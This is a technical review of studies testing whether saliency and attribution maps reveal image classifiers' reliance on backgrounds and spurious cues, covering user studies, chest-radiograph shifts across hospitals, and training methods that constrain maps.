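In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A small convolutional network trained on these pictures could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without an animal, so it had learned the backgrounds.

They made maps of this network with 15 attribution methods and compared each map with two targets using the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM measures how closely two images match in brightness, contrast and local pattern, and equals 1 if they are identical. The strict target puts all the attribution on the background and none on the animal. The lenient target also puts none on the animal, but weights the background by the method's own map of the same scenery without an animal.

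Similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98 for the lenient target and from 0.063 to 0.70 for the strict one. Adebayo and colleagues take the high lenient scores as evidence that the maps identify the background cue. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, scored 0.98 on the lenient target and 0.075 on the strict one. Because the lenient target comes from the method under test, a high score mainly shows that adding the animal hardly changed the map, and a map that marked a few scattered bamboo leaves could score well.

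The strict target may also be incorrect. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) reports that a network trained on the same data was accurate on the animals alone, on the backgrounds alone and on both together. The Waterbirds experiments give reason to expect this, since networks that relied on the background there had also learned the bird. Some attribution on the dog could therefore be correct.

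Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds, and maps made with the gradient, Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
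| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With the gradient and SmoothGrad, people's median rating was lower for the background-reliant model than for the sound one, so the maps may have had some effect. With Integrated Gradients, the median was the same for both. Most testers of the background-reliant model said the map had not highlighted what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Testers rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

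Li and colleagues found highlighted branches in camera-trap photographs that had correct labels, so people who rely on the predictions in this way would get no warning from those photographs.

### One picture in four networks

In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues took small grey pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset and made maps of the same picture with four networks. One network was trained to classify clothing. The other three were trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet, so the clothing was out-of-distribution for those three. If maps visibly signalled unfamiliar images, the clothing network's map should look different from the others.

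| Attribution method | Digit network: SSIM | Digit network: rank correlation | ImageNet network: SSIM | ImageNet network: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| LIME | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| VarGrad | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Each figure compares the clothing network's map with another network's map of the same picture. For the gradient and Integrated Gradients, the two maps look moderately alike, but their pixel rankings are unrelated. This could happen if both maps outline the same shoe but differ in which parts of it count for the predicted class and which count against it. For a few methods, such as guided backpropagation, the pixel rankings are also somewhat similar.

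It would therefore be hard to tell from such a map whether the network had ever been trained on clothing. This result fits the watermark experiments of Clark and colleagues, in which the picture's appearance explained much more of the map than the network's training did. The result is less informative about new camera sites because it comes from changing the network while keeping the image fixed, so it does not show how one network's map changes between a familiar photograph and a shifted one.

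The user study also ran a version of this test, with dogs of breeds the model had never seen. People did not recommend the model, but their reason was again the predicted labels. These were bound to be wrong because the model had no label for those breeds.

### When nobody knows the cue in advance

In the bird and dog experiment, the researchers knew which cue to look for, but someone checking a new classifier usually doesn't. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) therefore tests what happens when the cue is unknown. Its example is an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's text tag in the corner of the radiograph.

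The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a text tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images of other classes and counted how often the prediction changed to the cue's class. They called a network spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for all three cues.

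When the tag was in the picture, the spurious networks' maps marked it. For dogs, the gradient map's similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag was 0.71 for the spurious network and 0.76 for a normal network, which ignores the tag. For hand radiographs, the spurious network's similarity was higher, as it should be, but only by 0.65 to 0.56. As with the watermarks on cats and dogs, a highlight alone is poor evidence that the network relies on what is highlighted.

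An engineer who doesn't know about the hospital tag may only look at images without it. On those images, the gradient maps of spurious and normal networks had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 across the three tasks. Adebayo and colleagues call scores of 0.2 to 0.4 weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But the engineer has only one network and nothing to compare it with. Even with a second network, a difference between the maps would not show that the tag was the cause, since two normal networks trained separately might also differ this much. For guided backpropagation, the similarity was 0.64 to 0.75, so even a direct comparison might have missed the problem.

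The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it. A blur has no outline, so a map that marks the background could mean the network uses the blur, the scenery or both. Unusual light at a camera site could create the same ambiguity.

Adebayo and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves. They told some participants that the model might rely on a spurious cue and did not tell the rest. One group saw SmoothGrad maps. Another saw scores from TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. A third saw the training images that most influenced the prediction, and a control group saw only the predictions.

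| Participants saw | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who were not told about a cue, SmoothGrad maps lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3 on the same 1-to-5 scale. That shows more caution, but 3 is the middle of the scale and would not keep a faulty model out of a hospital. Telling people about possible cues did not lower the rating further. The only group that rejected the spurious model knew about the cues and had TCAV scores, which require the user to name the concept first.

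Saliency maps work better for checking whether a model relies on a suspected cue than for finding unknown ones. Adebayo and colleagues advise making the map for an image that contains the suspected cue and for the class associated with it.

### Networks that have to use the cue

Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem they had found in the bird and dog experiment by making the object useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels by coin toss. Then they altered every image that had one of the two labels by blurring it, changing its brightness or hue, adding noise, or adding a watermark. A network with over 95% accuracy on new images from this set must be using the alteration.

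Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks in this way, and 70 reached that accuracy. Nearly all of the attribution should then fall in the region where the alteration can occur. They counted the same region for images without the alteration, because a missing watermark is also a clue. SHAP did best, with 69% of its attribution, on average, in a region that covered an average of 40% of the image. That is an enrichment of about 1.7, compared with 2.5 for a perfect map. Nearly a third of the attribution still fell on parts of the image that could not have helped the network.

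Attribution often failed to rise with accuracy. A network must have relied more on the alteration as it learned it during training, but only SHAP maps of watermarked images showed a consistent increase in attribution. SHAP also gave fainter watermarks less attribution, although the networks used them just as successfully. This is a serious weakness because people need the most help with cues they cannot easily see. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test their chosen method by training a network that must use a known cue and checking whether the method highlights it.

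A network may also combine several features, which makes its maps harder to read. Kim and colleagues trained networks on simple images containing various combinations of a letter, a large box and a small box. The labels followed known rules, and the researchers checked that the networks had learned them. They counted a map as successful if more than half of its attribution fell on the objects that determined the label.

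When the label depended on a single object, most methods succeeded on average, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did not. The results were worse when the image also contained objects that the network ignored, and worse still when the rule combined objects. Under one such rule, the label depended on the large box if the small box was present, and on the letter otherwise. No method succeeded on every type of image for any conditional rule. Integrated Gradients highlighted almost every object under all seven rules in the study, so its maps hardly indicated which rule a network followed.

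Kim and colleagues then replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. Even for the single-object rules, every method now put far less than half of its attribution on the right object in the types of image where it did worst. Real camera-trap photographs are more cluttered than these images, so the results on black backgrounds are probably optimistic.

### A cue that is missing from the photograph

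A map can only highlight what is in the picture, but a classifier can fail because a familiar cue is gone. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) added a red square to the corner of the training photographs of sheep and left it out of the test photographs. The network had learned to use the square, so it often labelled sheep without one as cows.

A Grad-CAM map for one of these mistakes mainly highlighted the sheep. The map may have been accurate, since the sheep's body could well have provided what evidence there was for "cow". But it gave no hint that the red square had caused the mistake. Someone looking at the map would probably conclude that the network had based its prediction on the animal and confused two similar species, and might try to fix the problem by collecting more pictures of sheep.

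Saliency maps could mislead in the same way on camera-trap images. A classifier that identifies coyotes partly by a bush may label a coyote "bobcat" at a site with no bush, even though the map highlights only the animal. Agarwal and colleagues classed most of CLIP's errors as object-driven because the map was on the object, but missing scenery could have caused some of those errors.

Bacha and George look for the cause in the training images instead. They first score how closely a training image is related to the test photograph:

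$$s=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{train}},\,\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{test}}\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\ell$ for the loss on each image. The score is high if the change in weights that reduces the loss on the training image would also reduce it on the test photograph. The gradient of $s$ with respect to the training image's pixels then gives a map of that training image. For the mislabelled sheep, the highest-scoring training images were sheep with the red square, and the map highlighted the square.

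In a test of the method on 1,000 pairs of small photographs from CIFAR-10, one extra training step on the top-ranked 20% of a training image's pixels lowered the loss on the test image by 0.08 on average, while a step on a random 20% raised it by 0.08. This supports the method in general, but the comparison with Grad-CAM rests on a single photograph. The basic limitation still applies to any map that can only mark pixels in the test image.

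### Maps at a new hospital

Planted cues show whether people can find a fault in a model, but users at a new site need to know whether a particular prediction is likely to be wrong. To test this, Chapagai and colleagues trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They then tested both on 25,554 radiographs from other NIH patients, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi.

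The study covers 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. Each model made 303,768 decisions, each on whether one radiograph showed one finding. A flag is a decision that the finding is present. Between 47% and 66% of flags were wrong, depending on the model and site, so there were many errors to detect.

For each flag, Chapagai and colleagues computed the enrichment of the whole chest region. A low value means much of the attribution fell on the background, which in this study is everything outside the chest. The measure doesn't require knowing where the disease is, so a hospital could compute it for every new patient. However, it doesn't detect maps that highlight the wrong part of the chest, and these were common. In the 520 Stanford cases where radiologists had also marked the finding, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of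 the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer.

Before the analysis, the researchers hypothesized that maps for the same finding would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital, that wrong flags would have less concentrated maps than correct ones, and that using enrichment along with the model's confidence would make errors easier to detect.

Support for the hypothesis about new hospitals depended on the model. The convolutional network's maps became less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi. They did not become clearly more concentrated for any finding. From NIH to Stanford, the median enrichment fell from 1.94 to 1.71 for an enlarged heart and from 1.51 to 1.32 for a collapsed lung. The transformer's maps changed in both directions. In Hanoi, they became less concentrated for four findings and more concentrated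 for two.

An average over all findings would have hidden the change in the convolutional network, whose median enrichment was 1.60 at NIH and 1.59 at both Stanford and Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues attribute the similarity to differences in case mix, and their counts show how this could happen at Stanford. Infiltration, a term for hazy areas in the lung, had unusually diffuse maps and made up 22% of the network's flags at NIH, but the Stanford labels don't include it. Leaving it out raises the Stanford average, which can offset a fall in the other findings.

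### Confidence with and without enrichment

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a score can detect errors by measuring its AUROC for ranking correct flags above wrong ones, where a useless score gets 0.5. They compared enrichment with the model's margin, how far its output lies above the threshold for raising a flag. They also combined the margin with a mirror test, which checks whether the model gives a similar output for the mirror image, and then added enrichment to that combination.

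| Model and site | Margin | Enrichment | Margin and mirror test | With enrichment added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| Convolutional network, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| Convolutional network, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
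| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

Enrichment was nearly useless in five of the six rows and worse than the margin in all six. It did no better within individual findings. Among the combinations of finding and site with enough flags to test, enrichment beat chance in 3 of 20 for the convolutional network and none of 23 for the transformer, while the margin beat chance in 14 and 18, respectively.

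The likely reason is that false alarms also come from evidence inside the chest. A confident false alarm about a lung nodule requires something that looks like a nodule, which is usually in the lung. The maps did depend on what the models had learned, since replacing the last layer's weights with random ones made the Grad-CAM maps almost unrelated to the originals.

Adding enrichment to the combination increased AUROC by at most 0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either model at any site. For the convolutional network in Hanoi, adding enrichment lowered AUROC by 0.023.

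That loss occurred because the relationship between map concentration and correct flags reversed between hospitals. Chapagai and colleagues fitted the combination on NIH patients, as a developer would before selling the model. At NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often, so enrichment received a small negative weight. In Hanoi, such flags were right more often, so the negative weight pushed the combined score in the wrong direction. LIME and SHAP maps changed in the same way as Grad-CAM maps, so a quirk of Grad-CAM is an unlikely cause.

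In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest enrichment lowered that share to 50.3%, while keeping the half with the largest margin lowered it to 42.1%. At NIH, selecting by enrichment raised the share of wrong flags from 63.6% to 64.8%. Even when the researchers refitted the combination with labels from Hanoi, enrichment brought no clear improvement for flags.

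Case mix partly explains the reversal. At both NIH and Hanoi, enrichment within single findings was typically close to chance at distinguishing correct flags from incorrect ones, with median AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.53. Much of the difference between the hospitals therefore comes from which findings the network flagged, how concentrated the maps for those findings usually are, and how often the network was wrong about each. Knowing this does not help a hospital that wants to use one rule for all findings, because it cannot know its mix of errors in advance.

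Missed findings were a partial exception. When the convolutional network failed to flag a real finding, its map tended to be more concentrated on the chest than when it correctly raised no flag. This suggests that the network picked up real evidence of the finding, but not enough to reach the threshold. The margin already contains most of this information, and combining the map with the margin in a model fitted at NIH gained at most 0.008. Refitting with local labels gained between 0.024 and 0.052 in three of the four tests at the new hospitals. This analysis was exploratory, and refitting requires labelled cases that most hospitals lack when they first install a model.

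The study has several limitations. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some "wrong" flags at NIH are probably real findings that are missing from the labels. Their maps would look like those of correct flags, which would make enrichment appear less useful there. Panels of radiologists labelled the images from Stanford and Hanoi, so this problem is smaller at the new hospitals, where enrichment still added little. Chapagai and colleagues also tested only one way of summarising a map. Disagreement between attribution methods, for example, might be a better sign of failure. The study also didn't have radiologists read the maps. A radiologist might notice that a map highlights a rib when it should highlight the heart, which enrichment measured over the whole chest would not show.

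### Images from unknown classes

Attribution gradients can be much more useful for recognising images that belong to none of the classes the model was trained on. *GAIA* (2023) describes a method for this, based on the observation that maps of such images tend to be messy. Many of the gradients of the class score with respect to the network's internal activations are exactly zero when it classifies a familiar image, but fewer are zero when the image is from an unknown class.

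One version of the method counts these gradients. For channel $k$ with activations $A^k_{ij}$ on a grid of $W$ by $H$ positions, it computes the fraction that are not zero:

$$\epsilon_k=\frac{1}{WH}\,\Big|\Big\{(i,j):\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\neq 0\Big\}\Big|.$$

The image's score is the square root of the sum of $\epsilon_k^2$ over all channels and layers used, and a high score suggests an unknown class. Another version uses each channel's average gradient, as in Grad-CAM, but combines the gradients for all classes instead of using only the gradient for the predicted class.

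The table gives the AUROC, as a percentage, for separating familiar images from unknown ones, using the better of the two versions for each dataset.

| Familiar images | *GAIA* | Highest class probability | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3 | 89.5 | 95.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.9 | 74.3 | 81.8 |
| ImageNet | 91.9 | 79.3 | 93.4 |

*GAIA*'s results on the two sets of small photographs are impressive, and its ImageNet results are good but not the best. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ImageNet images, it would still accept 37% of the unknown ones. It also works less well on vision transformers.

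The ImageNet experiments suggest that people would not see this signal in an ordinary map. When the method used gradients for the predicted class only, its AUROC fell to 78.1, slightly below that of the highest class probability. Most of the benefit came from combining all the classes and treating the last layer separately, and a heat map for one class shows neither. The method also doesn't measure whether the attribution falls on the background, because it ignores location.

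A coyote at a new camera site differs from the unknown images in the *GAIA* tests because "coyote" is one of the model's classes. Every unknown image in those tests was certain to get a wrong label, so rejecting it could only help. At a new site, many labels are still right, and a detector that rejected every unfamiliar-looking photograph would discard them too. Such a detector might be useful for a species the model has never seen.

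### Shifts in a whole set of images

Detecting that a set of images has changed is easier than detecting a single error. Suppose background shares are roughly normally distributed, and the average at a new site is higher by a fifth of a standard deviation. A random photograph from the new site would then have a higher share than one from the old site only 56% of the time, so a single map would barely help tell the sites apart. With 500 photographs from each site, the difference between the averages would be about three times its standard error, which is hard to attribute to chance.

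In *Explanation Shift* (2023), Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues develop a detector of this kind for tabular data, using SHAP values as the attributions. They train a second classifier to tell the attributions of familiar examples from those of new ones. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the model is using its features in the same way on both sets. If the classifier succeeds, its weights show which features' attributions have changed.

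The argument for monitoring attributions is that they can reveal changes that the predictions don't. SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so two examples with different predictions must differ in at least one attribution. Two examples with the same prediction can also have different attributions. Mougan and colleagues give the example of a model that adds two inputs. In the old data the first input lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2, and in the new data the ranges are swapped. The predictions have the same distribution as before, so someone monitoring only the predictions would miss the change, but the attributions have changed places.

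With a camera trap, the object might contribute 1.5 to the average coyote score and the background 0.5 at the old site, with the two reversed at the new one. The scores would look normal while the background's share rose from 25% to 75%. This is a problem only if the background no longer helps identify coyotes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a version of the example in which the correct answers are still the sum of the two inputs, apart from random noise, so the model is as accurate as before despite the large shift in its attributions.

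Mougan and colleagues also tested a case in which two inputs keep their individual distributions but become slightly correlated, with a coefficient of 0.2. The correct answer was the product of the inputs, plus a little noise. With 50,000 examples from each set, tests on each input separately found no change (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), while the same tests on the SHAP values gave p-values below $10^{-147}$. A simple test of the correlation between the inputs would also have found the change easily, because the correlation's standard error with that many examples is about 0.0045.

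A better reason to monitor attributions is that they should be unaffected by changes that don't affect the model. In theory, a feature that the model never uses has a SHAP value of zero however much it changes, so a new rock that has no effect on the classifier would raise no alarm. The watermark experiments showed that image methods may not have this property, so a harmless change in scenery could still set off an alarm.

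The hospital data show that an alarm would also be hard to interpret. A monitor tracking average enrichment over all flags would have missed the convolutional network's shift at both new hospitals, while one tracking each finding separately would have detected less concentrated maps at both. But that shift accompanied a fall in the network's average AUROC for the findings at Stanford, from 0.857 to 0.824, and a rise in Hanoi, from 0.829 to 0.893, perhaps because the Hanoi labels were cleaner.

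An alarm is therefore a reason to have experts label some of the new images. Chapagai and colleagues argue that hospitals would do better to use these labels to adjust the model's thresholds and confidence scores than to calibrate a map-based check. At Stanford, the convolutional network still ranked radiographs for edema (fluid in the lungs) with an AUROC of 0.83, but with the threshold set at NIH, it flagged only one of the 121 cases.

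## What happens when models are trained to keep their maps off the background

If a model fails at new sites because it relies on the background that its map highlights, training it to keep its maps off the background should make it more accurate at those sites. Several groups have trained models this way. Most wanted better classifiers, but their results are also evidence about what causes the failures. The results are hard to interpret mainly because a method that changes the maps usually changes something else too, such as the training images, the mix of images in each batch or the learning rate.

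### Penalties outside an expert's mask

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, started from the common assumption that a model with good maps generalises well. They used masks that mark where the relevant evidence should be, and compared four penalties. The first, GradMask, penalises the input gradient outside the mask:

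$$\lambda\left\|\frac{\partial\,|S_1(x)-S_0(x)|}{\partial x}\odot(1-m)\right\|_2,$$

where $S_0$ and $S_1$ are the two class scores, $m$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. An older penalty, Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), uses the gradient of the log probabilities instead.

The other two penalties act on the network's internal features. ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the mask and penalises the distance between the shuffled image's features and the original's. The adversarial penalty trains a second network to tell the two sets of features apart, and trains the classifier to fool it. For comparison, Viviano and colleagues trained a network on the shuffled images without a penalty. This changes the data but doesn't constrain the map.

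The first experiment used artificial images in which the number of crosses, one or two, determined the class. In the training images, a small box in one of the bottom corners also indicated the class, but in the test images the box was in the opposite corner. An ERM network learned to rely on the box and had an AUROC of about zero on the test images. All four penalties moved the attribution away from the box and improved generalisation, and training runs with better maps also had better AUROCs, as expected when the misleading cue is in one place outside the mask. The network trained on shuffled images also generalised, although its maps still marked the box.

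Viviano and colleagues then built two tasks from chest radiographs. In the first, the network had to detect an enlarged heart in images from two collections. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one collection, and in testing 90% came from the other. The mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image. In the second, the network had to detect pneumonia, which was misleadingly linked to the direction of the X-ray beam. The masks were boxes around the pneumonia.

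They scored each map by keeping its brightest pixels, as many as the mask contains, and computing the IoU between those pixels and the mask. The IoU figures below are for Integrated Gradients.

| Training | Heart: AUROC | Heart: IoU | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
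| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial penalty | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled background, no penalty | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

With no misleading link in the data, ERM scored 0.93 on hearts and 0.76 on pneumonia.

Because the bright region and the mask have the same size, an IoU of $v$ means that a fraction $2v/(1+v)$ of the bright pixels is inside the mask. On the heart task, ActDiff therefore raised that fraction from about 50% to 73% but recovered only 0.03 of the 0.23 AUROC lost to the shift. On pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the fraction fell from about 10% to 4%. Viviano and colleagues now doubt the usefulness of saliency maps for diagnosing this kind of failure.

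One explanation Viviano and colleagues give is that a mask cannot remove a confounder that is also inside it. A different X-ray machine can change the contrast of the whole image, including the heart, so a network could recognise the hospital without looking outside the circle. A bush at a camera site is more like the box in the artificial images. The medical results are therefore weaker evidence about bushes than about hospitals. Viviano and colleagues also caution that they tested only small medical datasets with large shifts.

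It is also doubtful that the penalty produced ActDiff's gain on pneumonia. When Viviano and colleagues included much smaller penalty weights in their automatic search, the search selected about $10^{-12}$, and the AUROC was 0.71. They suspect that even tiny weights have a strong effect when the masks are small. But a weight of $10^{-12}$ should hardly affect training, so something else probably helped, such as a learning rate almost 600 times lower than the ERM network's. The result still shows that a network can generalise better while its maps get worse.

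The choice of validation images also matters. Viviano and colleagues chose the settings using images in which the misleading link was reversed, as in the test. Someone preparing a classifier for an unknown hospital may not have such images. When the validation images had the same link as the training images, and the penalty weight was fixed at 1, none of the penalties beat ERM on pneumonia. On hearts, GradMask still beat ERM, 0.74 to 0.64. The network trained on shuffled backgrounds did best on both tasks, scoring 0.78 on hearts and 0.43 on pneumonia, which is still worse than guessing.

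### Matching maps across environments

Li and colleagues reported a more encouraging result with a method that needs no masks, which they call Distributionally Robust Explanations (DRE). It takes two training photographs of the same class from different environments, $x$ and $x'$, and blends them:

$$\tilde x=\tau x+(1-\tau)x'.$$

The random number $\tau$ is usually close to 0 or 1, so about two-thirds of the blends are at least 90% one photograph. DRE then makes a map $g$ of each photograph and of the blend. The full loss is

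$$\ell+\lambda\,D\big[g(\tilde x),\;\tau g(x)+(1-\tau)g(x')\big]+\gamma\big(\|g(x)\|_1+\|g(x')\|_1\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss and $D$ measures the mismatch between the map of the blend and the blend of the maps. A map that is equally bright everywhere would satisfy the mismatch term trivially. The last term discourages this by penalising the total size of the maps.

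No term in the loss identifies the object, so a model can have perfectly consistent maps while relying on the background, even though a map that depends on one site's scenery is expected to be inconsistent across sites. The earlier coyote classifier is an example because its score, $2a+b$, is linear. Blending two photographs blends their readings, so the object's contribution to the blended score is the same blend of its contributions to the two original scores. The same is true of the background, so the mismatch is zero whatever weight the background has. Deep networks are not linear, so the term does constrain them, but it pushes them to behave linearly between photographs, not to ignore the bush.

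The size penalty doesn't clearly favour the object either. In a network that averages over positions, if a map has no negative values, its total rises and falls with the class score. Unless the maps are rescaled first, the penalty therefore lowers the score, and it reduces evidence from the coyote as much as evidence from the bush.

Even so, average accuracy was higher with DRE than with ERM, at 53.0% versus 46.1% at new camera sites and 79.5% versus 77.5% on new VLCS collections. About half of the total camera-trap gain came from Location 100, where accuracy rose from 49.8% to 64.1%. At Location 43, it rose by 0.2 points. The average insertion score at new sites rose from 0.584 to 0.644, and the example maps were more concentrated on the animals. The ERM accuracies came from an earlier benchmark, so differences in implementation may account for part of the accuracy gain.

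Li and colleagues also tested the two extra terms separately, with VOC2007 as the new collection.

| Training | Map mismatch (lower is better) | Insertion score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.000 | 0.758 | 74.6% |
| Mismatch term only | 0.909 | 0.756 | 78.1% |
| Size penalty only | 0.364 | 0.698 | 71.2% |
| Both terms | 0.773 | 0.772 | 80.2% |

The size penalty alone gave the most consistent maps and the lowest accuracy. The mismatch term alone gave most of the gain in accuracy, although it reduced the mismatch by only 9%. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that consistent maps make the model accurate. Li and colleagues also do not explain why the full method has a mismatch of 0.773 in this test but 0.229 in the main results for the same collection. They rescaled the mismatch relative to ERM, but ERM's own figure varies only from 1.000 to 1.120, too little to explain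 the gap.

Results from CGC, an earlier method that trains maps to stay consistent when an image is transformed, support the same conclusion. On the camera traps, CGC cut the mismatch to 0.387, but its insertion score was only 0.298, and its accuracy was 47.8%, less than two percentage points above ERM's.

### Learned masks and bounds on a background change

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, replace the expert's mask with a learned one. Their method, ALIGN, trains a second network, the masker, to find a small, smooth region that is enough to keep the classifier confident when everything else is hidden, and whose removal makes the classifier lose confidence. The classifier then learns to match its Grad-CAM map to the mask.

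This design is circular. The classifier trains alone for the first 200 steps. If it learns to use the bush in that time, the mask that best preserves its predictions will include the bush, and the next stage will train the classifier's map to stay on the bush.

Hong and colleagues support the method with a bound on how much a new background can increase the error. For outputs and labels between $-1$ and 1, and labels that vary equally in both environments, they state that the mean squared error changes by at most

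$$4\,\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[f(x)]\big|.$$

As stated, this bound is false, and it fails in the case that matters here. Suppose the labels $+1$ and $-1$ are equally common, and the classifier outputs a background reading that equals the label at the old site and the opposite label at the new one. The average output is zero at both sites, so the bound implies that the error does not change, but the squared error rises from 0 to 4.

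A corrected version holds for pairs of images $x$ and $x'$ with the same object and label $y$ but different backgrounds. The change in squared error is

$$(f(x')-y)^2-(f(x)-y)^2=\big(f(x')-f(x)\big)\big(f(x')+f(x)-2y\big),$$

and the second factor is never larger than 4 in size. A model whose output barely responds to the background therefore loses little when the background changes. This is a statement about reliance, and it leaves open whether matching a Grad-CAM map to a mask reduces reliance.

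Hong and colleagues tested ALIGN by training on one environment at a time and testing on each of the other three. The table shows the average of the twelve resulting accuracies for each dataset. SGT and SGDrop also use saliency during training, but SGT hides the least important pixels, while SGDrop hides the most important features.

| Training | VLCS | Camera traps |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.6% | 31.1% |
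| SGT | 63.4% | 33.7% |
| SGDrop | 60.5% | 34.5% |
| DRE | 64.2% | 32.7% |
| ALIGN | 65.9% | 31.8% |

ALIGN has the best average on VLCS by 1.3 points, but on the camera traps it beats only ERM. DRE's large gain on the camera traps shrinks to 1.6 points, and its gain on VLCS disappears. This is not a fair replication of DRE, because with only one training environment, DRE has no second one to blend with. The networks were also smaller than those Li and colleagues used.

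An ablation suggests that mask quality mattered little for accuracy on familiar VLCS images. Average accuracy was 87.4% for ALIGN and 86.9% without the map-matching term. Using a greyscale copy of the photograph as the mask gave 86.4%, slightly better than the 85.7% from a general-purpose segmentation model.

*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces EGAT, a method that trains a model's Grad-CAM map to resemble a guide image, which by default is the photograph in greyscale. EGAT also trains the predictions and maps to stay stable under small adversarial changes to the photograph. A greyscale guide is a poor way to keep maps off the background because it rewards attribution on anything bright, including a pale sky.

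EGAT also comes with a bound. If only the background changes, by an amount $\Delta$, then

$$\|f(x')-f(x)\|\le\|\nabla_{\text{bg}}f(x)\|\,\|\Delta\|+\frac{\kappa}{2}\|\Delta\|^2,$$

where $\nabla_{\text{bg}}f$ is the gradient on the background pixels and $\kappa$ limits how quickly the gradient can change. The bound is sound, but it concerns input gradients, and EGAT trains Grad-CAM maps. It is also most informative for small changes. A new camera site replaces the whole background, and the $\|\Delta\|^2$ term can then be so large that the bound allows any prediction.

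On VLCS, also with one training environment at a time, EGAT averaged 65.9% accuracy and ERM averaged 61.5%. Comparisons with DRE and SGDrop are unreliable. For each of these methods, three pairs of mirrored tests, such as training on LabelMe and testing on SUN09 and the reverse, have identical accuracies within the pair, which looks like a copying error. The ablation covers only familiar environments, so it does not separate the effect of the maps from the effect of adversarial training in new environments.

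One comparison does favour good masks. Models trained on Caltech101 averaged 36.9% accuracy on the other three collections with ERM, 41.3% with EGAT's greyscale guide, and 47.5% with human-labelled guides. This is the clearest sign in these studies that giving a model the object's location can improve its accuracy on new data. But keeping the greyscale guide and replacing Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad gave 45.1%, so more than half of the gain from 41.3% to 47.5% was available without any information about the object.

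### Changing the photographs instead of the maps

Researchers can also use masks without constraining the map, by putting the training objects on new backgrounds so that the background no longer predicts the label. In the Waterbirds experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues, this change greatly raised ERM's worst-group accuracy.

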